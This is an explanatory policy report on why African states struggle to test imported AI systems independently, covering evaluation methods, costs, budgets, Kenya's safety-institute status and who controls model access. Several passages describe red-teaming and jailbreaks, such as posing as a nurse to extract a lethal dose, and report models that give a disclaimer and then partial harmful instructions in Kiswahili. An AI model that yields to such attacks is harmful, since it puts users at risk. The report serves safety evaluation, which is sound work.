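# Why African countries lack the capacity to independently test whether imported AI systems are safe

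## What testing an AI system involves, and what African states can do today

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what risks it carries. Most of the AI used in Africa comes from foreign companies, mainly American and Chinese. Those companies and government institutes in a few wealthy countries do most of the safety testing, and few African states can check the results for themselves. Some researchers attribute this to a shortage of money, computers and trained staff. Others blame foreign control over the models and the tests, or argue that existing tests cover the wrong dangers. There is also a serious argument that a country with many other needs can rely on tests done elsewhere. In this debate, "safe" means safe for the people who use a system, or are subject to its decisions, in the place where it is used. An imported AI system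 is a model, application or device built abroad and used locally, whether it is bought, licensed or accessed online.

Suppose a foreign company offers Kenya's Ministry of Health a chatbot that answers health questions in Kiswahili. If a mother writes that her two-year-old has had a fever for three days and has stopped drinking, officials would want to know whether the chatbot tells her to go to a clinic, and whether it still does so if she misspells half the words or slips into English. They would also want to know whether the doses it gives match the medicines that Kenyan clinics stock. The company will have answers, and the developer of the underlying language model may too, but both have something to sell. A government institute in London or Singapore may have tested the model, but is unlikely to have tested this chatbot. To find out for itself, the ministry needs a test and someone able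 to run it.

### The steps of a test

Testers first decide what would count as harm. Two nurses could agree on whether a system "fails to send a child with danger signs to a clinic", but "gives bad medical advice" is too vague to score. Developers have already made some of these decisions and built them into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that let anyone compare models. The ministry could borrow OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, but Kenyan researchers at the technology company Qhala found that it neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western clinical assumptions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding in its study of twelve African evaluation projects.

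Testers then need prompts, the messages they send to the model. Translating existing prompts is quicker than collecting new ones. Masakhane, a pan-African community of language researchers, had people translate two English benchmarks into six African languages. One benchmark contains school science questions, and the other contains questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods. But a translated question keeps the assumptions of the place where it was written. Prompts drawn from what patients ask in Kenyan clinics would suit the ministry better, though they would take longer to collect. The ministry would probably also want red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. For example, a tester might pose as a nurse to get the chatbot to name a lethal dose. If a prompt like that gets the model to break its own safety rules, it is called a jailbreak.

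Testers also need access to the model. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, and outsiders reach them through an API, a connection through which one program sends text to another and gets a reply. A tester who sees only what goes in and what comes out has black-box access. White-box access means that the tester can also examine the model's internal workings. Anyone with a large enough computer can do white-box testing on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. Black-box access would be enough for much of what the ministry wants to know, since a wrong dose is visible in the answer. It is less useful for finding faults that no tester has thought to provoke, and Adan and colleagues consider it insufficient for rigorously testing many safety properties. Using an API also costs money. Researchers often cover this with API credits, an allowance from a developer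 or cloud company to use its models or computers without paying, but the credits run out.

Running the test is the most mechanical part. Software sends each prompt to the model and stores the replies, often repeating prompts because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In February 2025, a group of government institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and Singapore's institute ran the main tests on its own platform.

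Thousands of answers then have to be graded. People who read the language can do this, but slowly, so testers usually use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In the February 2025 exercise, an AI judge scored the answers and human annotators checked its scores. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate, 18.9%, in Japanese. A second exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. Disagreement in that exercise ranged from 15% to 41% depending on which model was the judge, and in most risk categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

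If an AI judge erred on 15% of a thousand Kiswahili answers, it would misgrade 150 of them, which could hide the difference the ministry might be looking for between a chatbot that fails twenty times and one that fails sixty times. The tasks in July 2025 concerned fraud and leaked data, so the error rates may not carry over to health questions. Still, people who read Kiswahili should check a good sample of an AI judge's grades before anyone trusts it in that language. Some failures are hard even for a careful grader to classify. In the February exercise, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes opened with a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, and a judge that looks for polite refusals could easily pass such answers.

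A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers often replace or adjust their models, so the ministry would have to repeat the test after every update while the chatbot was in service. Repeated testing takes computing power, and none of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documented having any beyond what the current project used. Masakhane made a smaller version of AfroBench, its benchmark for 64 African languages, partly so that other people could afford to run it.

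The last step is to publish the results, or at least share them with decision-makers. A tester who needs the developer's permission to do this may be unable to warn anyone, even if the test was excellent.

### The model and the service

The discussion so far has blurred the distinction between a model and a service. A model is the trained program that turns prompts into answers. The ministry would be buying a service, which consists of a model plus the company's standing instructions to it, the medical documents it consults, filters, an app or a phone line, and a way to pass urgent cases to a person. Abubakari Saddiq Adams, an IT governance consultant, writes in CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* that a single AI service used in public services may depend on outside cloud computing, APIs and other companies' models.

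A service can be bad even if the model it uses is good. For example, the documents might list a malaria drug that Kenya no longer recommends, or the text-message version might cut off the sentence that tells the mother to go to hospital. A company can also build a good service on a mediocre model by filtering it tightly. Model risk is the danger that comes from what a model can do, and deployment risk is the danger that comes from how and where people use it. A foreign institute that has examined the model can tell the ministry a fair amount about model risk but very little about deployment risk. The ministry could study deployment risk itself without seeing the inside of the model, provided the company let it try the finished service.

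### Independence and capacity

Independent evaluation is testing in which the evaluator chooses the methods, can run and repeat the tests, and publishes without needing approval from the developer or the test's host. This definition follows Adan and colleagues, who require an evaluator to have freedom of judgement and publication, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so. An evaluator can meet some of these requirements without meeting them all. For example, a university team on borrowed credits may be free to publish but lose its model access next month, while a well-equipped contractor may have signed away the right to publish.

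This is a demanding standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testers, issued its own minimum conditions in December 2025. They include open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and try again, enough time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations with an African evaluator and found none that documented all of these conditions, but they concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Falling short of independence therefore does not by itself distinguish an African body from a European university laboratory.

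A testing body's capacity has four parts. *People* means staff who can design a test, read the languages and understand the field, which for the chatbot means clinicians as well as programmers. *Equipment* covers computing power, testing software and test data. *Access* is the ability to query or examine the system, on known terms, for as long as the work takes. *Legal authority* is the power to require that access, demand documents, and act on a bad result by refusing, restricting or withdrawing the system. Adan and colleagues discuss the first three at length and deliberately leave legal protections for testers outside their framework. A state also needs the fourth, because a regulator with no power to act on a dangerous fault can only publicize it.

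### How much AI Africans use, and where it comes from

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the widest comparison of AI use between countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces content such as text or images, in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymised usage data that its own software collects, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The world figure was 17.8%, and South Africa was the only African country above it.

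| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Same value as other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | No |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 14.8% | No |
| Senegal | 12.4% | 13.9% | No |
| Morocco | 10.5% | 11.7% | No |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 10.1% | Yes, 11 others in West Africa |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | No |
| Ethiopia | 6.4% | 7.6% | Yes, 7 others in East Africa |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 7.2% | No |

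In the last column, a country's figure may be a regional average. Microsoft uses one where it lacks the data to estimate a country directly, which affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Nigeria's figures match those of Niger, Togo and nine others to the decimal in every period, so its 10.1% is almost certainly a regional average rather than a measurement of Nigeria. Kenya's 8.7% matches the value for much of Central Africa, but its earlier figures differ, which suggests that Microsoft estimated Kenya directly. By the second quarter of 2026, the world figure had risen to 18.8% and the Global South's to 16.2%, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

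A survey by the research company GWI produced a very different figure for Kenya. It found that 97.5% of Kenyan internet users had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest rate among 54 countries, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports this figure alongside Microsoft's. GWI surveyed people who were already online, while Microsoft estimates a share of everyone of working age, but this difference can explain only part of the gap. If it explained all of it, only about 9% of working-age Kenyans would be online, whereas Microsoft puts internet access across the Global South at 65.7%. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers such surveys, what people count as an AI tool, and use on phones that Microsoft's data may miss. The true share for Kenya very likely lies between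 the two figures, but neither source provides enough information to determine where.

Nobody appears to have counted what share of the AI systems used in Africa comes from abroad. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the dependence qualitatively: Africans often get access to AI through American and Chinese companies, Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa. Some models are African, such as InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI trained for five African languages, though it used Microsoft's computers through free credits. Any percentage would also depend on what was counted. If a Nairobi company builds a farming assistant on an American model, a survey could reasonably classify the service as either Kenyan or foreign. Most general-purpose models used in Africa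 can confidently be described as imported, but this is much less certain for finished services.

### Which public bodies can test AI now

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members aimed to develop shared testing methods and have since published three joint tests, including the two from 2025 described above. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

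Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its status is unclear. In the Network's mission statement, the founders described themselves as the leaders of their respective "AI safety institutes and offices". Adan and colleagues accordingly write of a "Kenya AISI" and say it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Yet Segun and colleagues had stated in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek are co-authors of both papers, so the discrepancy is hardly a dispute between opposing groups.

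It is more likely that the two papers use "institute" for different things than that Kenya founded one in between. The dates for a founding don't fit well, because the later paper credits the Kenyan institute with work in February and July 2025. The Kenyan record also suggests that the word has two meanings. Philip Thigo, the president's Special Envoy on Technology, represented Kenya at the safety network's founding meeting, and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* names no Kenyan institute. The government launched its national AI strategy on 27 March 2025, according to EY (2025). *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says that under this strategy Kenya would "potentially" develop a national AI risk and safety institute. Before the launch, Kenyan staff had already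 taken part in a joint test under an institute's name.

On 30 June 2026 Kenya's Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer the strategy and coordinate policy (CIPIT, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). In September Thigo spoke about a planned declaration on AI safety with Britain, Australia and others, but Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) again mentions no institute. The same month Kenya signed a declaration of cooperation on responsible AI and research with the American developer Anthropic (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Such cooperation might give Kenyan testers access to models, but a declaration alone doesn't empower them to insist on it.

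As far as public records show, the Kenyan institute has no founding law, published budget or published staff total. The only hint of its size is that each of the two joint reports from 2025 lists about four Kenyan authors, but the number of staff may be much lower or higher. "Kenya AISI" is most likely the name of a small team inside government, perhaps working through the envoy's office, that has real expertise but no separate legal existence.

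Of the four parts of capacity, Kenya has some people. Public records show no dedicated computing power, and in the joint tests its staff worked on results from models that other institutes ran. Legal authority looks weakest. An undated guide from the law firm CMS, *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, says there is "currently no regulatory oversight of AI in Kenya". The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. That might help someone refused a loan by an automated system, but it doesn't oblige a foreign developer to open a chatbot to inspection.

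Other African governments have done less. Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the states measured, and the Global Center on AI Governance (2025), summarising their paper, named just five countries with meaningful activity: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Activity can also mean work other than testing. Several countries have teams that do the related work of responding to computer security incidents, and new bodies are planned or have just opened, such as the standards centre in Eswatini that Omelo reports on in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

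Much of the continent's practical skill in testing AI is outside ministries and regulators. Researchers at two public universities in South Africa, Witwatersrand and Johannesburg, built a benchmark for five southern African languages and ran it on their own machines and paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding. Adan and colleagues rate the project as one of only two in their sample with a high degree of independence. It tested whether models could recognise the sentiment of tweets. Testing the safety of medical advice is very different, but people with these skills could learn to do much of it alongside clinicians. Kenya's health ministry could commission such a team now. The ministry would have to include the team's access to the chatbot and its right to publish in the purchase contract, because no Kenyan AI law yet provides either.

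## The first explanation: too little money, computing power and trained staff

Many people who write about AI safety in Africa think a lack of money explains much of the gap in testing capacity. They also point to shortages of two things money buys, the chips that run large models and the staff who can design a test. This is the easiest explanation to quantify, although some of the best-known numbers measure something other than testing.

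### The case for scarcity

Segun and colleagues describe Africa as having "computational poverty"; by their figures, it has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and 2% of its data centres. They think this limits testing, because groups with little computing power struggle to run complex automated evaluations of the most advanced AI models. Such evaluations are central to the work of many safety institutes elsewhere, and the African institute that Segun and colleagues propose would need advanced computing to run them.

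*Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, an essay that the American think tank Brookings published in February 2025, explains that testing even open-weight models, which are free to download, requires chips, electricity and an internet connection. Only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Funders of African AI mostly want it to improve health care, farming or schooling, so the essay advises safety researchers to present their work as a way to protect those projects. Visa rules and travel costs also keep African researchers out of the networks where others exchange methods.

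Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, define capacity broadly to include skilled researchers, evidence about local effects, testing platforms and red-teaming. They doubt that individual countries can assemble all this fast enough, since published advice on building national AI governance allows 12 to 24 months or longer. They propose a permanent regional task force, which they consider a more efficient use of scarce resources.

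People who do the testing support this view. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, many of whom named computing power as a major obstacle. Time is another obstacle. Before Indian researchers could run a well-known English test of social bias in their own country, they had to check its question templates by hand, have people confirm the templates were relevant, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new scoring measures.

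Dias also argues that the poorest countries naturally put dealing with hunger and ethnic violence ahead of testing AI, which seems to me the strongest point for the scarcity view.

According to this argument, a health ministry won't pay for even an inexpensive test if it values the test less than the vaccines or nurses the same money would buy.

### What the computing figures measure

Only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs, according to a guest post by the founders of two African AI organisations on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The post, *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), analysed usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a data-science competition platform that Lee co-founded. About 1% had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in their own offices.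 Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

These figures concern research and model training. Tsado and Lee illustrate the gap with a developer in a rich country who can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African counterpart may wait up to six days. Testing a commercial chatbot doesn't require training a model. It requires only a laptop, a connection and money for fees. And 5% of 11,000 is 550 people, far more than a national testing team would need.

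The prices in the post also look high. A budget of $1,000 a month for two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, works out at about $17 an hour. In another example in the post, start-ups pay $5,000 a month for five hours a day on the same chip, or about $33 an hour. Amazon charged close to $33 an hour at the time for a server with eight A100s, so Tsado and Lee may have used the price of a whole server, although a small test needs only one chip.

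Another common figure compares the price of a GPU with national income per person. According to the Brookings essay, an A100 costs 22% of GDP per head in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. These percentages are too low for an A100 bought outright, which cost around $10,000. GDP per head was roughly $6,000 in South Africa and $2,000 in Kenya, so the percentages imply a price of only $1,300 to $1,500. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile phone operators' trade association GSMA, gives the same percentages for Kenya and Senegal but refers only to "a GPU", and that price would fit a good gaming card. At $10,000, an A100 would cost about five years of average Kenyan income.

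A student could not afford that, but a ministry compares prices with its budget, and GSMA notes that the absolute cost of computing is similar across regions. The supply of computing within Africa is also growing. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plans to deploy 12,000 GPUs with Nvidia. Some aid programmes also pay for computing, though they tend to favour people who build AI systems. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 120 AI ventures GPU credits over six months for work on development problems.

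### How many people can test AI

The best available evidence on staff is GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026). It used keywords to sort job advertisements, academic papers and public code repositories from across Africa into seven skill categories, including evaluation and quality assurance.

| Type of record | Total | Share classed as evaluation | Approximate number |
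|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 9,937 | 14.16% | 1,407 |
| Research papers | 25,489 | 3.37% | 859 |
| Code repositories | 27,349 | 0.63% | 172 |

Employers seem to ask for evaluation skills much more often than researchers and programmers show them. But each record has only one main skill, and 64% of the repositories are classed as linguistic. A benchmark for African languages could easily have been counted as linguistic rather than evaluation. The keywords may also have put some ordinary software-testing jobs in the evaluation group, so the true gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

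GSMA also surveyed experts, who rated evaluation the scarcest of the seven skills, at 1.9 out of 5 for availability. The researchers wrote to 333 organisations but thank only eleven for taking part in the surveys and interviews. All the Central African ratings are whole numbers and all the East African ones are multiples of a half, as one would expect if one person responded from Central Africa and two from East Africa. The acknowledgements list one organisation from Chad, one from Kenya and one from Ethiopia. The report's description of East Africa's shortage of evaluators as "critical" is therefore probably based on two people's ratings.

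Emigration is even harder to measure. GSMA's *AI Talent in Africa* describes a brain drain to Europe and the Gulf that is "hollowing out senior expertise", and Dias also writes that skilled people are leaving for better pay. There doesn't seem to be a count of how many evaluation specialists emigrate. GSMA wants the number of specialists in evaluation, governance and the running of AI systems to grow by 200% by 2030, but nobody could check this without a starting number.

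Some of the work can be done without specialists living in the country. A Kenyan engineer who has moved to London can still design a test for Nairobi, and a nurse who grades answers in Kiswahili needs a few days' training rather than a degree in machine learning. Staffing a permanent public body is harder because it needs senior staff who stay, and the 1,407 advertised jobs suggest that it would have to compete with private employers for them.

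### The cost of a year's testing

In the joint test of February 2025, two models each answered 699 prompts, giving 1,398 answers in each language. Suppose an African team ran a test of the same size in five languages, with people rather than an AI judge grading every answer.

If two graders each spend three minutes on an answer, grading takes about 140 hours for one language and about 700 for five. If the team repeats the test six times a year to keep up with new releases, covering two models each time, grading takes about 4,200 hours a year, or a little over two full-time jobs. In practice, the team would divide the work among about ten part-time graders, two for each language.

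The other costs need more assumptions:

- **Wages.** Graders earn $15 an hour, which is generous in most African countries. An engineer and a test designer work full time at $40,000 a year each.
- **Translation.** The average prompt has 60 words, and translation costs 15 cents a word, including a check by a second translator. The team translates the prompts once a year.
- **Model fees.** Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. An English question and answer might take 1,000 tokens. Models often split African languages into smaller fragments, so allow 3,000, plus 5,000 for the reasoning that many models write before answering. Prices vary enormously, so take a steep one of $50 per million tokens.

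| Item | Quantity per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 4,194 hours | $62,900 |
| Translation | 209,700 words | $31,500 |
| Model fees | 41,940 answers | $16,800 |
| Permanent staff | 2 people | $80,000 |
| Total | | about $191,000 |

Most of the money would go to paying people, and less than a tenth to computing. Doubling the model fees would add only $17,000. Grading time affects the total much more. If long medical answers took ten minutes each to grade instead of three, grading would need about 14,000 hours and cost $210,000, raising the total to about $338,000. Rent, equipment and management would add to either total. The team could save money by having an AI judge grade most answers and people check a sample, but AI judges make errors in African languages.

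Using local data can add costs that have little to do with poverty. Dias describes how AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, tried to assess AI safety without breaking data protection laws. It had to use blockchain cryptography and federated learning, a method that trains a model while the data stays on local devices. Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost. A government could reduce that cost by changing its rules.

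### What governments could afford

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed AI policy in twenty countries as of October 2025 and found that only a few governments had dedicated multi-year AI budgets. The table compares the reported amounts with the $191,000 test. The conversions for South Africa and Mauritius use approximate exchange rates from late 2025, and the figures for Kenya and Senegal divide each country's multi-year plan into equal parts.

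| Country | Announced money for AI | Approximate amount per year | Test as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | KSh 152 billion up to 2030 | $200 million | 0.1% |
| Senegal | CFA 26 billion, 2024–2028 | $9.2 million | 2% |
| Ethiopia | 1.13 billion birr, 2025/26 | $7.7 million | 2.5% |
| South Africa | R98.5 million, 2025/26 | $5.7 million | 3% |
| Mauritius | Rs 25 million, 2025/26 | $550,000 | 35% |
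| Zambia | K8 million, period not given | $335,000 | 57% |

The amounts cover different things. Ethiopia's goes to its national AI institute, South Africa's to research programmes, and Mauritius's to AI in the public sector. Kenya's is a commitment in a strategy, mainly for infrastructure, and the government may never spend it. But even if Kenya spent only a hundredth of what it has promised, the test would cost about a tenth of that, so it is hard to blame a lack of money. Kenya's government has chosen to spend on other things, perhaps with good reason.

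A year of testing, by contrast, would take more than half of Zambia's allocation. Many countries have less. Egypt's strategy has no budget lines, and Nigeria launched its own with $3.5 million from UNDP, UNESCO, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Onunwa and Shehu count about 34 countries that had published no AI policy or roadmap.

Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council to establish a shared task force but leave open which institution would host it. Sharing makes good financial sense for small states because the two permanent staff cost the same however many countries use their results. Each extra language adds about $22,000 a year to the calculated cost. Segun and colleagues want benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Testing in 25 would cost about $640,000 a year, or $16,000 for each of the 40 countries in Smart Africa, the alliance that initiated the Council. Dias cites estimates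 of 1,500 to 3,000 African languages in total. Testing in even 1,500 would cost over $33 million a year, assuming the team could find graders for all of them.

### The expensive kinds of test

Some tests, such as running a very broad set of benchmarks, cost far more than reading a chatbot's answers. Stanford University's HELM project compared 30 models across 42 kinds of task, with more than 17 million queries. According to Dias, it spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 GPU-hours on open ones. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost another $58,500, bringing the total to nearly $100,000, or about $3,200 per model. An African university would find that total expensive, but a government or a large donor could pay it.

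Tests of AI agents cost more because an agent may work for hours on a single task, rereading its files and earlier steps. If one attempt uses five million tokens at an average of $5 per million, it costs $25. That average allows for the lower price of text the model has already read. A test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost $50,000 per model, or $600,000 a year for the twelve model versions in the language test. The testers would also have to build the simulated computers the agent works on.

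Experts are the main expense in testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Twenty specialists working for two weeks at $100 an hour would cost $160,000 for one model and one kind of danger, before any spending on secure premises. The testers might also need a comparison group that attempts the same tasks without AI.

White-box testing of the largest open-weight models requires powerful machines. Dias reports that Google Cloud's most powerful GPU offering costs about $64,000 a month, or $768,000 a year. Renting it for two weeks at a time would be much cheaper, but researchers who study a model's inner workings often don't know in advance what they will need to run.

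Wealthy governments pay for this work through their institutes. Dias puts the 2025 allocations at $82 million for the US institute, $65 million for the UK's, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. The UK allocation would pay for the five-language test about 340 times. Brazil initially set aside about $7 million for trust and safety, and India about $2 million. No African state in the table above, except perhaps Kenya, could match the UK institute's funding without giving up all its other AI plans.

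### What African teams have done cheaply

African researchers have produced useful tests on very small budgets. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that builds language technology, used only 20 GPU-hours in an evaluation that Adan and colleagues examined. Even at the $17 an hour implied by Tsado and Lee, those hours would cost $340. The South African team described earlier built its benchmark, SAfriSenti, without outside funding.

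These examples somewhat understate the real cost. Universities paid the salaries of the people who made SAfriSenti, for example. A team can also finish one project on goodwill and spare computing time but be unable to repeat it when the next model comes out. Still, the examples suggest that African researchers can test AI without large data centres.

The most ambitious recent example is GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. GSMA and Zindi launched a public challenge in March 2026, and 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks (prompts intended to make a model behave unsafely). The organisers removed duplicates and had several AI judges score each remaining attack on validity, cultural relevance and evidence that the model had failed. They kept only attacks that worked repeatedly, which left 4,216 tests in eight languages, a third of them in Swahili. About 325 tests concern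 unsafe medical advice. If the topics are spread evenly across languages, roughly a hundred of those are in Swahili, and a Kenyan health ministry could use them.

If each attack took five minutes to write, participants put in about 3,500 hours of work, which would be worth $52,500 at $15 an hour. The reliance on AI judges is a weakness, because such judges did comparatively badly in Kiswahili in the joint test of July 2025. People who read the languages should check a sample of the 4,216 tests before anyone treats them all as sound.

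The tech.africa article *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out that the benchmark material published on 29 July 2026 also lacks scores or failure rates for any model. Scores for the models that participants attacked would mean little, since the organisers selected prompts on which those models had already failed. But scores for other models, or for later versions of the same ones, would be informative. Under the assumptions used above, putting all 4,216 tests to one model would cost about $1,700 in fees, and having two people grade every answer would cost about $6,300. An organisation that could run the challenge could surely find that $8,000.

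### Where money is the obstacle

A lack of money does block some kinds of testing. Few African states could afford regular tests of advanced agents, expert studies of weapons risks or year-round white-box testing of the largest models, and no state with hundreds of languages could afford to test in all of them. A government that uses a donor's grant to pay for one good test may also have nobody left to repeat it a year later, when the model has changed. For the poorest states, even the five-language test may be a bad use of scarce funds unless they share the cost.

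But a lack of money doesn't prevent basic tests of what chatbots say in major African languages. Kenya, Senegal, Ethiopia and South Africa could each pay for these tests with a small part of the sums they have announced, and the work depends more on fluent readers than on GPUs. Segun and colleagues are right that computing power limits some automated evaluations, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, testers mainly need permission to use the model and money to pay for that use.

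The health ministry's chatbot would be even cheaper to test, because it is a single service in one main language. If two clinicians each spent five minutes grading each answer to 699 prompts, they would need about 117 hours in total. At $40 an hour, grading would cost less than $5,000, and collecting the prompts would be extra. The ministry could afford that, but money alone would not give its testers access to the chatbot.

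## The second explanation: others control the models and the tests

A Kenyan health ministry with enough money to pay graders would still need the company's permission to test the chatbot, and it might end up grading answers to questions chosen in another country. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and treat it as separate from the capacity gap. African researchers often contribute data, translations and whole sets of tasks, but other people usually set the rules, run the models and can end the work. If that is right, extra money and computing power won't make African testers independent as long as the suppliers keep these powers.

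### Two kinds of authority

Adan and colleagues divide power over a test into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funds and model access that the test needs.

Design authority has two levels. People with framework authority set the rules, such as what counts as harm, which AI judge grades the answers and how to analyse the results. People with content authority add questions, data or translations within those rules. For the ministry's chatbot, a nurse who writes fifty questions about fever has content authority, and the official who decides that an answer fails if it doesn't mention a clinic has framework authority. The company that can switch off the test account has infrastructure authority.

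Crossing design authority with infrastructure authority gives four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Designs the test? | Controls the resources? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or only in part | No | Kenyan staff graded Kiswahili answers in the February 2025 joint test, using Singapore's rules and platform |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | Masakhane designed Uhura, its benchmark in six African languages, but ran it on American companies' models with free credits |
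| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or in part | Sunbird AI designed and ran its own study of speech recognition on a foundation's grant |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed in the July 2025 joint test |

"Extractive" is a harsh word for the Kenyan case, since Kenyan staff wrote the Kiswahili analysis and appear as co-authors. Adan and colleagues say they are criticising the arrangements, not anyone's work.

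### The twelve African projects

To see which arrangements occur in practice, Adan and colleagues looked for evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects with good enough public documents. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They don't claim the sample is representative. Their search terms included "compute", "API" and "benchmark", so they were probably more likely to find a university's benchmark than a hospital's private check of an app.

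Eight of the projects received a rating for independence. "Minimal" means that the African participants contributed content but couldn't run or continue the test. "Partial" means that they controlled design and publication but depended on resources that someone could withdraw. "High" means that only a lack of resources limited them.

| Project | Who designed it | Where the resources came from | African participants' independence |
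|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test, February 2025 | Outsiders | Singapore's platform | None |
| Joint test, July 2025 | Outsiders, with some Kenyan tasks | The lead institutes' platforms | Minimal |
| Uhura | Africans | OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | Africans | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Africans | Five short-term grants and credit schemes | Partial |
| InkubaLM | Africans | Microsoft credits | Partial |
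| Sunbird AI | Africans | A Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Africans | University computers and paid cloud services | High |

Two of the other four were medical studies in which no African researcher worked on the design or analysis. Neither of the remaining two, Qhala's critique of HealthBench and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, involved running any models.

Adan and colleagues' main result is that African teams with design authority alone never got beyond partial independence. This follows almost entirely from their definitions. A team that designs its own test on resources someone else can withdraw counts as "partial", so no such team could have scored "high". Adan and colleagues admit that the definitions build in some of the link between infrastructure and independence, but they think the cases add this finding.

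The line between two of the arrangements is also blurry, which makes the label "dependent innovation" less informative than it seems. Under the coding rules, a grant counts as the evaluator's own resource and a provider's free credits count as partial control. Adan and colleagues applied these rules to InkubaLM, noting that its maker, Lelapa AI, also had some protection from its venture funding. But they coded the resources of Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as wholly external, even though all three used credits and IrokoBench also had grants. If they had coded all three as partial, the only projects left under dependent innovation would be the two that ran no models. The independence levels would stay the same.

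The table supports the control explanation better than the headline finding does. Sunbird trained the speech models it tested, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models to its own data, so neither had to ask a foreign company for access to a commercial product. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench relied on such access, and none was rated above "partial". The study therefore includes no highly independent African test of an imported commercial model, which is the kind the health ministry needs.

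### How API credits work

A researcher who wants free credits describes a project to the company that runs the model, and the company decides whether to grant them. When the credits run out or expire, the researcher has to apply again.

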